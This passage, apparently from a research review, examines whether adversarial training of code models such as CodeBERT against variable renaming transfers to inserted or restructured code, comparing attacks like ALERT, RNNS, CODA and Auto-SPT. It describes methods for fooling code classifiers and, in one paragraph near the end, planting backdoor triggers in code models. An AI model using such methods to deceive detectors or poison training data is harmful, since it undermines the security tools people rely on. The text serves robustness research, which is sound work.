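Both the pool of candidate names and the search algorithm affect how many programs an attack can break. *Variable Renaming-Based Adversarial Test Generation for Code Model* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared seven search algorithms and three sources of names on four tasks. It measured each attack's success rate, the share of originally correct predictions that the attack flips. On a task that asks which programming problem a Java file solves, a genetic search succeeded in 72.5% of cases with random strings as names, but 56.0%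 with natural-looking names like ALERT's. Developers flagged at least 97% of the random strings as abnormal and fewer than 10% of the natural-looking names. Restricting an attack to natural names therefore makes it weaker, and training a model against it leaves out the more harmful names outside the pool.

Even when two attacks choose from the same kind of names, one can miss successful renamings that the other finds. Wen and colleagues ran a genetic search and another search called RNNS separately on the kind of names ALERT uses, and counted a success if either worked. The average success rate was 56.2%, compared with 47.8% for ALERT's own combination of searches. A model that withstands ALERT may therefore still fail on combinations of ALERT's candidate names that ALERT never tried.

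### Tests on stored adversarial examples

Yang and colleagues tested whether training on ALERT's examples helps against an attack that searches differently. They built MHM-NS, a variant of MHM that samples from ALERT's pool of natural names, so that the two attacks differ only in their search. They fine-tuned CodeBERT and GraphCodeBERT on the original training programs plus at most one ALERT example per program, and measured accuracy on the test programs with which ALERT or MHM-NS had fooled the original models.

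| Task | Model | Accuracy on ALERT's examples | Accuracy on MHM-NS's examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability detection | CodeBERT | 88.11% | 80.46% |
| Vulnerability detection | GraphCodeBERT | 89.04% | 80.81% |
| Clone detection | CodeBERT | 87.31% | 59.33% |
| Clone detection | GraphCodeBERT | 91.70% | 48.28% |
| Authorship attribution | CodeBERT | 87.36% | 63.89% |
| Authorship attribution | GraphCodeBERT | 96.21% | 98.72% |

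The original models got all of these examples wrong, so an accuracy of 48% to 99% looks like strong transfer. But in five of the six cases it is lower than the accuracy on ALERT's own examples, and on clone detection it is much lower. The exception is authorship attribution with GraphCodeBERT, where the test set has only 132 files. One possible reason for the lower accuracy is that MHM-NS renames more variables per program than ALERT does.

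However, the starting point of 0% is misleading, because Yang and colleagues kept only examples that had fooled one particular set of weights, and any further training changes the weights. For a rough idea of how much this matters, Wen and colleagues tested adversarial examples made for one pretrained model on another that had received no adversarial training. On average, only 24% to 33% of the examples fooled the second model, depending on the attack. A different model without adversarial training would therefore get roughly 70% of such examples right.

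Over the three tasks, the ALERT-trained models average 67.9% (CodeBERT) and 75.9% (GraphCodeBERT) on MHM-NS's examples, which is about what a substitute model would score. On ALERT's examples they average 87.6% and 92.3%, clearly more than a substitute would. This comparison suggests little transfer from ALERT to MHM-NS, but it may understate the transfer, because a retrained CodeBERT probably keeps more of the old CodeBERT's weaknesses than a different model would share. A better control would be the same model fine-tuned for equally long without adversarial examples.

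The same doubt applies to a recent test on code summarization, in which a model describes a function in English. Duan and colleagues trained models on examples from one attack and tested them on stored examples from others. Besides ALERT, they used BeamAttack, a renaming attack from *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* (Du, Wen and colleagues, 2023). BeamAttack decides which identifiers to rename first by the type of statement they appear in. Duan and colleagues measured performance with BLEU-4, which scores a summary from 0 to 100 by its overlap in four-word sequences with a reference summary. Every stored example had reduced the original model's score to 0.

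Models tested against either of two renaming attacks, ALERT and BeamAttack, did slightly better when trained on the other attack than when trained on the same one. On BeamAttack's examples, the ALERT-trained models averaged 13.66 and the BeamAttack-trained models 12.96, while on ALERT's examples, the BeamAttack-trained models averaged 13.56 and the ALERT-trained models 12.93. Either the models became more robust to renaming in general, or much of the improvement came from retraining itself. For clone detection, Duan and colleagues report more mixed results, with some models doing best against the attack that supplied their training examples.

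### Running the attack again

Unlike a stored adversarial example, a real attacker can adapt to the retrained model. Wen and colleagues measured how much this matters for CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5. They fine-tuned each model on successful adversarial examples from half of the test programs, tested it on stored examples from the other half, and ran the same attack again on the retrained model. The table shows success rates, averaged over all models and tasks, for attacks that use ALERT's kind of names.

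| Attack | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning, stored examples | After fine-tuning, attack run again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | 46.3% | 22.8% | 39.0% |
| Genetic algorithm | 50.6% | 22.9% | 42.9% |
| ALERT | 49.0% | 21.6% | 38.9% |
| RNNS | 46.6% | 24.4% | 35.0% |
| MHM | 37.8% | 23.4% | 27.9% |

On stored examples, fine-tuning seems to cut the success of greedy search by about half, but less than a third of that improvement remains when the search runs again on the fine-tuned model. For MHM, about two thirds remains. On vulnerability detection, greedy search succeeded slightly more often after fine-tuning than before. These results are for the attack used in training, which should be the easiest to defend against, so little robustness may be left to transfer to another attack.

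Wen and colleagues also fine-tuned models on examples from a purely random search, the weakest of their attacks. After fine-tuning, stored examples from that search succeeded 6.0 percentage points more often, with most of the increase coming from clone detection and vulnerability detection. Training on weak examples may therefore not help even against the attack that produced them.

The results for MHM in its original paper are better. Zhang, Li and colleagues classified C and C++ files by which of 104 programming problems they solve. They added 2,000 MHM examples to about 39,000 training files, trained new models from scratch and attacked them with MHM again. MHM's success rate fell from 71.3% to 46.4% for an LSTM, an older kind of sequence model, and from 92.1% to 54.7% for ASTNN, a network that reads syntax trees.

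If their explanation is right, adversarial training should help against every renaming attack. Some programs in the dataset used the variable name `sushu`, Chinese for "prime number" in Latin letters, which was a strong clue to the problem being solved. MHM fooled a model by replacing it with `maxindex`. Adversarial examples weaken the link between such names and the label, so a model trained on them should rely less on names, whichever attack changes them. But more than 45% of the attacks still worked after this training, so the models evidently still used names.

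In *A Black-Box Attack on Code Models via Representation Nearest Neighbor Search*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2023) ran different renaming attacks on adversarially trained models. Their attack, RNNS, represents a large pool of variable names from real code as vectors and uses the replacements that have worked best so far to predict which part of the pool to search next. They ran RNNS and MHM on CodeBERT models that Yang and colleagues had fine-tuned on ALERT's examples. They also trained CodeBERT models on RNNS's examples and attacked them with RNNS, MHM and ALERT.

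| Task | Attack | Success on undefended model | After training on ALERT | After training on RNNS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | MHM | 39.66% | 28.17% | not tested |
| Clone detection | RNNS | 46.50% | 12.90% | not tested |
| Vulnerability detection | MHM | 50.51% | 92.23% | 23.69% |
| Vulnerability detection | RNNS | 69.18% | 95.37% | 40.46% |
| Vulnerability detection | ALERT | 52.29% | not tested | 24.53% |
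| Authorship attribution | MHM | 64.70% | 43.26% | 23.58% |
| Authorship attribution | RNNS | 73.39% | 51.88% | 19.81% |
| Authorship attribution | ALERT | 34.98% | not tested | 14.28% |
| Java problem classification | MHM | 74.03% | not tested | 6.65% |
| Java problem classification | RNNS | 75.12% | not tested | 19.67% |
| Java problem classification | ALERT | 50.50% | not tested | 42.91% |

On clone detection and authorship attribution, training on ALERT's examples helped against both other attacks. RNNS's success rate on clone detection fell by almost three quarters. On vulnerability detection, however, the ALERT-trained model was far more fragile than the undefended one, and almost every attack succeeded. Yang and colleagues had measured 88% accuracy for an ALERT-trained model on stored ALERT examples for the same task. The RNNS paper gives no reason for the jump. The undefended models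 are not always exact counterparts of the defended ones, since the two groups' authorship models differed in clean accuracy by about eight points, but that can hardly account for a rise in success rate from 51% to 92%.

Training on RNNS's examples gave better results. It cut MHM's success rate by more than half on all three tasks, and ALERT's by more than half on two. Against the Java classifier, ALERT's success rate fell by only 7.6 percentage points, while RNNS's fell by more than 55. So training against one renaming attack can help against another, even one that can adapt to the retrained model, but the gain against one new attack does not predict the gain against a different one.

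RNNS was the strongest of the three attacks on every undefended model that Zhang, Ma and colleagues tested, which suggests that training on stronger attacks transfers better. But the models trained on RNNS examples were also trained differently, with contrastive learning, which generally teaches a model to represent related programs alike. The experiment can't separate the effect of this method from that of the stronger examples.

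### Transformations written by a language model

Hooda and colleagues at Google make a cleaner comparison of weak and strong training examples in *Auto-SPT*, because they keep the transformation types and training method the same and change only how the transformations are implemented. For example, two implementations that turn `for` loops into `while` loops can differ in which loops they convert and how they write the new counter, and some of these choices affect a model more than others.

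Their system also generates new transformations. In the design step, Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google language model, is given five Python programs and the list of transformations proposed so far, and must describe a new one that would work on all five. Repeating this step produced 20 new types, with names such as "Recursive List Comprehension Flattening" and "Nested Function Encapsulation with Dynamic Execution". Of 1,000 test programs, one type correctly changed 840 and another only 11, but every program had at least nine types that worked on it.

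For each type, the language model then writes 20 candidate implementations, each a program that reads Python code and prints a rewritten version. The system keeps the candidate *T* with the highest reward over *n* validation programs:

```
R(T) = (1/n) · Σ A(x_i, T(x_i)) · L(x_i, T(x_i))
```

*A* is 1 if the rewritten program still passes its unit tests and 0 if it fails. *L* is the distance between the original and rewritten programs according to a clone detector, where 0 means "same behaviour" and 1 means "different behaviour". A rewrite scores zero if it breaks the program, and otherwise scores higher the more it misleads the detector. Designing and implementing all 20 types takes 420 calls to the language model and costs less than $50. The saved implementations can then rewrite any number of programs without further calls.

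The last step combines transformations by beam search. Each round applies every available transformation to the five current versions of a program, discards results that are invalid or fail the tests, and keeps the five that are furthest from the original by the detector's measure. After ten rounds, the search returns the most distant version found. The table shows the average distance for four detectors. The four familiar types are renaming, loop exchange, changes to conditions and swapping the branches of an `if`. The earlier implementations come from ReCode, a 2022 benchmark.

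| Detector | Four familiar types, earlier implementations | Same types, Auto-SPT's implementations | Same types, five implementations each | Twenty new types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 0.243 | 0.514 | 0.533 | 0.947 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 0.092 | 0.115 | 0.147 | 0.721 |
| EmbeddingGemma | 0.285 | 0.292 | 0.390 | 0.803 |
| Snowflake Arctic Embed | 0.067 | 0.097 | 0.194 | 0.929 |

Better implementations of the same four types more than doubled the distance for CodeBERT but hardly changed it for GraphCodeBERT and EmbeddingGemma. The new types made a large difference for all four detectors. They also gave the search more transformations to choose from, but the column with five implementations of each type controls for this because it also contains twenty transformations. For CodeBERT, those twenty reached a distance of only 0.533.

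The distances vary widely between programs. For CodeBERT, the average distance of 0.514 has a standard deviation of 0.467, close to the maximum of 0.5 for values between 0 and 1 with that average. Most programs must therefore have ended up near 0 or near 1, so the average of 0.947 for the new types can be read as the search defeating the detector on roughly 95% of programs.

*Auto-SPT* attributes the strength of the new types to their diversity, and defines a measure for it. The diameter of a set of transformations is the greatest distance between any two versions of a program that *k* transformations from the set can produce. Diversity is this diameter divided by the average diameter after removing one transformation:

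```
diversity(T) = diameter(T) / mean over t in T of diameter(T without t)
```

If a set has a diameter of 0.8 and removing one transformation shrinks the diameter to 0.5 on average, the set's diversity is 1.6. If the remaining transformations can replace whichever one is missing, its diversity is 1. Hooda and colleagues prove that the strength of a sequence of transformations has an upper limit that depends on diversity, but a high limit does not guarantee that a strong sequence exists. In their measurements, diversity fell quickly as they added more implementations of the four familiar types, and going from 12 to 16 implementations barely changed strength. The new types stayed diverse even when all twenty were included.

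### Training on weak and strong implementations

Hooda and colleagues trained the CodeBERT detector with data augmentation rather than adversarial training. They rewrote each training program with a probability of one half, using one randomly chosen transformation from only the four familiar types. They trained one version of the detector on ReCode's implementations of these types and another on Auto-SPT's. They then tested both versions against the full beam search with ReCode's implementations, Auto-SPT's implementations of the same four types, and the twenty new types.

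Training on ReCode's implementations helped most against those same implementations. It helped only slightly against Auto-SPT's versions of the same four types, even though the detector had seen renamed variables and exchanged loops in training. Training on Auto-SPT's stronger implementations improved robustness to both sets.

One explanation is that the stronger implementations make most of the changes that the weaker ones make, plus others. The difference is not simply that they apply to more programs. Auto-SPT's renaming worked correctly on 760 of 1,000 programs and ReCode's on 989, and Auto-SPT's version worked on more programs only for loop exchange. A language model rewarded for distance may also have added extra changes to a transformation, such as new variables in a rewritten loop. The strong training set would then have contained more kinds of change, as well as stronger ones, even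 within the "same type" of transformation.

Even training on the strong implementations helped only slightly against the twenty new types. This is partly because the detector was trained on single transformations and then tested on sequences of up to ten. But the same training helped more against sequences of the familiar types. Training this detector on a stronger attack protected it against weaker implementations of the same types, but very little against new types.

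## Does training against renaming protect against inserted or restructured code, and the reverse?

Training against renaming can protect a code model almost completely against one insertion attack, in which the attacker adds an unused variable and searches for a name that makes the model err. The evidence for other pairs of rewriting families is much weaker. Most experiments that train on one attack and test on another use attacks that already mix families, such as renaming combined with inserted code, and some test only on stored adversarial examples.

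### From renamed variables to an inserted one

Yefet and colleagues compared several defences for code2vec on method naming. In describing adversarial training, they refer to the search that renames variables and don't mention inserted declarations, so they apparently trained the model against renaming alone. They then tested it against both renaming and insertion. Both attacks use the gradients of the model under attack, so the search was presumably rerun on each retrained model.

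Robustness in the table is the share of correct predictions that an attack fails to change. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong name, while the targeted attack has to make the model predict `run`. The last three rows show models without a defence, which Yefet and colleagues trained with smaller vocabularies.

| Training | F1 on original programs | Renaming, untargeted | Renaming, target `run` | Insertion, untargeted | Insertion, target `run` |
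|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100 | 6.00% | 51.52% | 22.83% | 77.63% |
| Adversarial training | 94.98 | 68.80% | 94.48% | 99.33% | 99.98% |
| Adversarial fine-tuning | 85.12 | 13.59% | 68.94% | 31.07% | 56.64% |
| Ordinary, 100,000 names | 98.99 | 2.61% | 32.48% | 19.64% | 68.58% |
| Ordinary, 50,000 names | 98.00 | 3.18% | 40.48% | 20.01% | 94.04% |
| Ordinary, 10,000 names | 92.66 | 6.56% | 45.78% | 31.13% | 94.55% |

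Adversarial training cut the success rate of untargeted renaming by about two thirds and that of untargeted insertion by 99%. The trained model was also more robust to insertion than to renaming when attacks were targeted. Yefet and colleagues picked ten target names at random, and the model's robustness across them was at least 99.97% against insertion and between 78.17% and 99.47% against renaming.

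The model probably improved more against the insertion attack, which it had not trained on, because that attack works mainly through the name of the new variable. Yefet and colleagues varied this name while keeping the type of statement and its position the same. Names chosen by a word-frequency statistic changed 16% of the ordinary model's predictions, random names changed 45%, and names found by gradient search changed 78%. Adding `int introsorter = 0;` to two unrelated methods made code2vec predict the name `sort` for both.

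An inserted variable also appears in only one place, whereas renaming changes a name everywhere it occurs. Yefet and colleagues suggest this is why insertion does less damage. A model that withstands a harmful name in several places should usually withstand one in a single unused declaration.

A defence that requires no retraining supports this explanation. It finds the variable whose vector lies furthest from the average of the other names and constants in the program, and replaces its name with a placeholder if the distance exceeds a threshold. Although this filter changes only names, it raised robustness to untargeted insertion to 96.73%, compared with 74.35% for renaming. The gain from adversarial training meets the definition of cross-family transfer, but it is much closer to transfer between two renaming attacks than to protection against inserted code in general.

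Without any defence, the smaller-vocabulary models' robustness to untargeted insertion ranges from about 20% to 31%, which gives a rough idea of how much it varies between training runs. Retraining alone therefore can't explain the 99.33%, but it could explain the 31.07% after adversarial fine-tuning, which is no better than the undefended model with 10,000 names.

Fine-tuning also lowered robustness to the targeted insertion attack from 77.63% to 56.64%, so training against renaming may have harmed robustness to insertion here. But the undefended models range from 68.58% to 94.55% on the same test, so a result for one target name is weak evidence.

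The drop in clean accuracy needs a similar correction. Yefet and colleagues tested only on methods that the original code2vec had named correctly, so that model has an F1 of 100 by construction and no other model can score higher. The undefended model with 100,000 names already scores a point lower. Adversarial training therefore probably reduces clean accuracy by somewhat less than the five points in the table.

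Other insertion attacks add more than a name. The survey *Security of Language Models for Code* (2024) describes DIP, an attack that uses the pretrained CodeBERT model to find vulnerable positions in a program. DIP then selects a statement from candidate code snippets, wraps it with an unused variable and inserts it at one of those positions. Duan and colleagues have a language model write one to four lines that look like a developer's work but have no effect.

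Neither attack depends only on one optimised variable name, so either would be a harder test for a model trained against renaming. DIP would be easy to use because it needs no information about the model under attack, and the ordinary and retrained models could be tested on the same programs. For the same reason, it would not show how well the retrained model resists an attacker that adapts to it.

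### Attacks that mix families

CARROT, an attack from *Towards Robustness of Deep Program Processing Models* (2022), renames identifiers and inserts dead code. It uses gradients and changes in the model's output to choose these edits by hill climbing, a search that repeatedly moves to a version of the program on which the model does worse.

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Models of Code via Code Difference Reduction*, Tian, Chen and Jin (2023) compared CARROT with two other attacks: ALERT, which only renames variables, and their own CODA, which combines structural rewrites with renaming. They retrained models on examples from each attack and tested them on examples from all three.

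CODA makes a program look more like programs with a different label. For each program, it finds the model's second most likely label and randomly samples 256 training programs with that label. It hides all identifiers, compares the programs' vectors, and keeps the 64 most similar to the original program.

CODA then changes the program's structure to match these references. Its 20 rules cover loops, branches, arithmetic shorthand such as `i += 1`, and constants. If 70% of the loops in the references are `while` loops, each `for` loop in the target becomes a `while` loop with probability 0.7. CODA creates 64 versions this way and keeps the one most similar to the references.

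Finally, CODA replaces identifiers with names from the references, starting with the pairs closest in meaning, and checks the model's prediction after each replacement. In one example, a classifier recognised a sorting function with a probability of 96.52%. CODA turned its `for` loops into `while` loops and renamed `a` and `n` to `t` and `len`, as in a function that checks for palindromes. The classifier then labelled the sorting function "palindrome" with a probability of 90.88%.

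Most of CODA's success comes from renaming. Averaged over five classification tasks, the full attack succeeded on 73.04% of programs against CodeBERT and 73.62% against GraphCodeBERT. These rates fell to 62.73% and 62.41% without structural rewrites, and to 35.14% and 26.24% without renaming. This comparison probably understates how effective structural rewrites can be, because CODA queries the model after every renaming but tries only one restructured version of each program.

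For the retraining experiment, Tian and colleagues split each test set in half. They attacked the first half, added one rewritten version of each program to the original training data and fine-tuned the models on the combined data. They then tested the fine-tuned models on stored examples from the second half that had fooled the original models. The table shows the share of these examples that the fine-tuned models classified correctly, averaged over two models and five tasks.

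| Examples used in training | CARROT's test examples | ALERT's test examples | CODA's test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARROT (names and insertion) | 59.84% | 53.27% | 53.75% |
| ALERT (names) | 47.98% | 59.94% | 60.86% |
| CODA (structure and names) | 63.64% | 66.96% | 76.68% |

Cross-attack averages of 50% or 60% are little evidence of transfer. They look like large gains because the original models score 0% on these examples by construction. But in the comparison by Wen and colleagues, a different model without adversarial training scored roughly 70% on such examples, which is higher than all six cross-attack averages in the table. That figure is only a rough guide because the two studies used different attacks and tasks.

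The experiment also doesn't control for additional data. The programs in the first half of the test set were new to the models, so training on rewritten versions of them added new labelled programs as well as examples of rewritten code. In authorship attribution, where the model identifies a file's programmer, the training set has 528 files and half the test set has 66, so training could include up to an eighth more files. A comparison with models fine-tuned for equally long on the same programs, unmodified, would show how much of the improvement came from the rewrites.

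Differences within a column are more informative, since the three training sets were the same size and the stored test examples were identical. Models trained on CARROT did better than models trained on ALERT in eight of ten cases on CARROT's examples, and worse in nine of ten on ALERT's. Training on the tested attack therefore usually helped more than training on the other one, and part of that advantage may come from the inserted code, which ALERT's examples lack. But CARROT and ALERT also choose names differently, and a difference in names alone can weaken transfer.

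The CODA column has no such pattern. ALERT training has a higher average than CARROT training (60.86% compared with 53.75%), but the difference comes from clone detection and from authorship attribution with GraphCodeBERT. CARROT training did better in six of the ten cases. The results therefore don't show that training on inserted code helps or hurts against structural rewrites.

Training on CODA worked best on average against all three attacks, including CARROT, even though CODA has no rule for inserting dead code. One might take this as evidence that structural training protects against insertion, but there are at least two other explanations:

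- CODA's training examples were stronger. When an attack failed on a program, Tian and colleagues used the rewrite that had lowered the probability of the correct label most. CODA succeeded on about 73% of programs and the other two attacks on fewer than half, so CODA's training set contained many more examples that had actually fooled the model.
- One of CODA's structural rules resembles insertion. It moves a constant into a new variable, so `println("Hello, World!")` becomes `String i = "Hello, World!"; println(i);`. The new variable affects the output, unlike dead code, but the model still receives an extra declaration.

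Accuracy on the original test programs changed by less than one percentage point after fine-tuning on any of the three attacks.

### Perturbing identifiers inside the model

Another way to train against renaming is to change the model's internal representation of a name, without choosing a new name at all. Li, Wu and Zhao (2022), in *Semantic-Preserving Adversarial Code Comprehension*, do this with a method called SPACE. A language model represents each subword of a program as a vector, called an embedding. SPACE adds a small perturbation to the embeddings of identifiers and searches for the perturbation that raises the loss most:

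```
min_w  E_(x,y)~D [ max_(‖δ‖ ≤ ε)  L(w, emb(x) + δ, y) ]
```

Here *emb(x)* contains the embeddings of program *x*, *δ* is the perturbation, and *ε* limits its size. The other symbols mean the same as in the min-max objective above. Unlike a name, *δ* can change continuously, so gradients can guide the search directly. The perturbed embedding doesn't have to correspond to any real name.

Two restrictions make SPACE's perturbation resemble a renaming. SPACE leaves the embeddings of keywords such as `for` unchanged and applies the same perturbation to every occurrence of an identifier. In the `countPositive` function, for example, the embeddings of all three occurrences of `values` would move in the same direction by the same amount.

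Li and colleagues tested SPACE on code search, where a model ranks functions by how well they match an English query. They measured mean reciprocal rank (the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct function) and multiplied it by 100. One Python test set replaces the names of all function arguments with generic ones such as `arg_0`.

| Model and training | Ordinary Python test | Test with generic argument names |
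|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | 67.2 | 27.2 |
| CodeBERT, all tokens perturbed | 67.5 | 28.3 |
| CodeBERT, SPACE | 68.3 | 32.6 |
| GraphCodeBERT | 69.2 | 35.2 |
| GraphCodeBERT, all tokens perturbed | 69.5 | 37.8 |
| GraphCodeBERT, SPACE | 70.6 | 41.3 |

SPACE improved the scores by 5.4 and 6.1 points on the set with generic names, but by only 1.1 and 1.4 points on the ordinary set. Perturbing every token helped less, although it covers more of the program. Perturbations that follow the rules of renaming thus seem particularly useful against renaming. Li and colleagues also report that SPACE reduced ALERT's success rate by more than 10%.

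These are gains within the names family. SPACE's training includes nothing like the other families, since it keeps the number and order of tokens the same and never perturbs the keywords that a loop exchange would replace. It could still help indirectly by making the model better overall. On vulnerability detection, SPACE raised clean accuracy from 62.08% to 66.01% for CodeBERT and from 64.06% to 66.12% for GraphCodeBERT. A model that improves on original programs may also score higher on restructured ones without being any less sensitive to the restructuring. Li and colleagues also tested SPACE on combined code transformations, but we can't tell from a combined result which family a gain belongs to.

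### Structural training that changes the program

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating and Enhancing the Robustness of Code Pre-trained Models*, trained against changes to both names and syntax trees. They fine-tuned GraphCodeBERT, PLBART, CodeT5 and UniXcoder on four tasks, adding the loss on altered programs to the ordinary loss. Their results don't show whether robustness transfers between names and structure in either direction, because they tested most of the models only on the kind of change used in training, and because the structural changes do not preserve what the programs do.

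The attack on names replaces a function's name with a random word. When a Python function that returns the larger of two numbers was renamed from `max` to `sum`, CodeT5 summarised it as the "sum of two terms". Training on such examples protected well against new ones. In translation between Java and C#, the attack lowered PLBART's BLEU score from 80.69 to 60.05, and training raised it to 81.21.

One structural attack deletes a random branch of the syntax tree and keeps the original label, so in translation the model has to produce output for code that is missing from the input. Training raised CodeT5's score on such programs from 47.69 to 66.07, but this reflects better guessing of missing code. It doesn't show that the model is less sensitive to equivalent loops or conditions.

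The other structural attacks rearrange the program's tokens into the order of a syntax tree traversal. Depth-first order follows each branch to its end before starting the next, while breadth-first order goes through the tree level by level. All the tokens remain, but the result is usually not a valid program. These attacks lower scores far more than a loop exchange does. CodeT5's translation score fell from 81.95 to 8.70 with depth-first order and to 11.94 with breadth-first order.

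Chen and colleagues tested transfer between breadth-first and depth-first order. After training on breadth-first order, CodeT5 scored 67.55 on depth-first programs, up from 8.70. The altered programs don't depend on any model's weights, so stored examples are not a problem here. Oddly, the score is also much higher than the 46.94 that CodeT5 reached after training on depth-first order itself.

The same thing happens in most of their other comparisons for translation and summarization. Training on the other order gave the better score in seven of the eight cases, which cover CodeT5 and UniXcoder, two tasks and both directions. A model should not normally do better on a change missing from its training data than on one included in it, so the scores may differ in some other respect, such as how they were averaged. Even if the scores are comparable, they cover only two ways of scrambling the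 same tokens and give no information about real structural rewrites.

### The directions in one table

The table below gives results from Yefet et al. and Tian et al. for tests on a single attack family. Arrows show robustness before and after training. Results on stored examples have no arrow because their 0% starting point would be misleading. "Empty" means neither study gives a separate figure.

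| Training family | Test: names | Test: insertion | Test: structure | Test: formatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 6.0% → 68.8%, new attack | 22.8% → 99.3%, new attack on the name of one inserted variable | empty | empty |
| Insertion | empty | empty | empty | empty |
| Structure | empty | empty | empty | empty |
| Formatting | empty | empty | empty | empty |
| Names and insertion (CARROT) | 53.3%, stored examples | empty | empty | empty |
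| Structure and names (CODA) | 67.0%, stored examples | empty | empty | empty |

Of the twelve table cells for training against one family of rewrites and testing on another, only one has a figure, and it comes from an insertion attack that is largely a renaming attack. There is more evidence than the table shows that training against renaming protects against renaming, since both SPACE and the function-name training of Chen and colleagues improved robustness to changed names.

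There are too few results to say whether transfer between renaming and insertion is symmetric. The closest thing to a test of the reverse direction is the small experiment in which Risse and Böhme trained vulnerability detectors against Yefet and colleagues' insertion attack and found no useful transfer. But their average covers all four families, including random renaming, which did so little damage that training had almost nothing to restore. The difference from code2vec's 99.3% could as easily come from the task and the tests as from the direction of transfer.

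For the mixed attacks, protection does depend on the direction of transfer. Models trained on CARROT were 22.9 percentage points less accurate on CODA's examples than models trained on CODA, but models trained on CODA were 3.8 points more accurate on CARROT's examples than models trained on CARROT. Similarly, models trained on ALERT were 15.8 points less accurate on CODA's examples than models trained on CODA, which were 7.0 points more accurate on ALERT's examples than models trained on ALERT.

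The simplest explanation for this is that CODA is the strongest attack and its examples already include renaming, which is the main part of the attacks that training on CODA protects against. Training on CODA would then help against those weaker attacks, but training on them would leave part of CODA uncovered. The result might instead mean that training on structural changes transfers to other families better than training on those families transfers to structural changes.

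Tian and colleagues already have most of what they would need to separate these explanations. They tested one version of CODA that only renames and another that only restructures code, but they report only how often each attack succeeds. Training one model on examples from each version, then rerunning both attacks on both models, would fill four cells of the table, including transfer from renaming to structure and the reverse. The examples in both training sets would need to be equally harmful, or the stronger renaming attack would again have an advantage.

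None of these attacks changes formatting, so a different experiment is needed to test whether robustness carries over between formatting changes and other rewrites. Separate results for each pair of transformations in Risse and Böhme's study would show this for data augmentation.

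## Why would a model overfit to the attack it was trained on?

Training against one kind of rewrite could reduce errors on that kind but not on others for at least three reasons. The model may learn to recognise the transformation's fixed template, such as an `if (false)` block, and ignore only that. It may stop relying on the cue under attack and switch to another that is just as easy to attack. Or the attack families may change different parts of the program, so that learning to ignore changes in one part doesn't help the model handle changes in the others.

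If a model has learned a template, it should fail on a new version of the same transformation. If it has come to rely on another fragile cue, it should become less robust to other families of transformations. If the families act on separate parts, its robustness to the others should stay the same. More than one of these explanations could be true of the same model.

### The question in image recognition

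Researchers studying image classifiers raised the question first. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) trained networks to sort photographs into 100 classes. They trained each network against one of five types of attack at one strength, then tested it against all five types at several strengths, 32 attacks in total. The L∞ attack limits how much any single pixel can change, while the L2 and L1 attacks limit the total change in different ways. A fourth attack changes the image's JPEG encoding, and the elastic attack warps the image.

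Training against strong elastic attacks generally improved accuracy against those attacks but lowered it against every other type. Compared with training against L∞ attacks, training against L2 attacks gave slightly lower accuracy against L∞ attacks but higher accuracy against everything else.

The group extended the experiment to eight attack types and 48 networks in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019). Their robustness score is a network's accuracy under an attack as a percentage of the best accuracy achieved by training against that attack. The last column averages the scores for six attacks that none of these networks had trained on, including artificial fog and snow.

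| Training | Clean accuracy | Score against L∞ | Average score, six unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| L∞, strength 4 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| L∞, strength 32 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 31.8 |
| L2, strength 2400 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 50.7 |
| L2, strength 4800 | 68.3 | 80.4 | 50.5 |

Moderate L∞ training triples the average score on unseen attacks compared with ordinary training. Stronger L∞ training raises the L∞ score further but lowers the average on unseen attacks from 42.3 to 31.8, losing more than a third of that gain. Lower clean accuracy can't be the whole reason, because the network with the strongest L2 training has even lower clean accuracy and still scores 50.5. Kang and colleagues conclude that the networks increasingly fit the L∞ attack itself.

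Later defences add a regularisation term to the training objective, a change meant to improve robustness to unknown attacks. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) instead proposes updating a model as new attacks appear, so that developers don't have to anticipate them all.

### Learning the template

Suppose an augmentation procedure inserts this block into every training program:

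```java
if (false) { int unused = 0; }
```

The model can lower its training loss by learning that unreachable code doesn't affect the label, or just as much by learning to ignore whatever follows the tokens `if (false)`. The second rule is narrower and probably easier to learn, but it fails when an attacker writes `while (1 > 2)` instead.

Backdoor attacks show that code models can learn such patterns. In these attacks, someone adds a trigger to part of the training data and changes the labels, so that the trained model gives a chosen output whenever the trigger appears. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi (2020), in *Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code*, found backdoors easy to plant in several architectures and languages. According to *Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding* (2024), the usual triggers are pieces of dead code and renamed identifiers, which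 are much the same edits that robustness training uses. But backdoors don't show that augmentation leads a model to recognise a template. Detecting a backdoor trigger directly lowers the training loss because the trigger predicts the label, whereas a block that augmentation inserts under every label gives the model no information about which label is correct.

If an attack uses the correct label to choose a rewrite, the rewrite can reveal that label. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) found that image classifiers trained on a one-step gradient attack became much more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones, because the perturbation gave the label away. The same could happen with code. If an attack always gives vulnerable functions names typical of safe ones, a model trained only on a fixed set of the results could learn to treat those names as a sign of vulnerability. Rerunning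 the attack during training would discourage that rule, since the attacker could fool the model by keeping the original names.

Another weakness of one-step attacks is that a network can learn to resist them without becoming robust to other simple attacks. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017) showed that this can happen when the network's loss becomes hard to approximate with a straight line, because the attack depends on that approximation. Yefet and colleagues also took a single gradient step per program when training code2vec, so this could explain part of its apparent robustness. Testing the model with an attack that doesn't use gradients would show how much.

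The best evidence for template learning in code comes from *Auto-SPT*, where training on one set of implementations of four transformations gave little protection against other implementations of the same four. Risse and Böhme similarly attribute their detectors' failure to features that the training transformations introduced, but their averages would look similar if the detectors had merely learned nothing about the other transformations.

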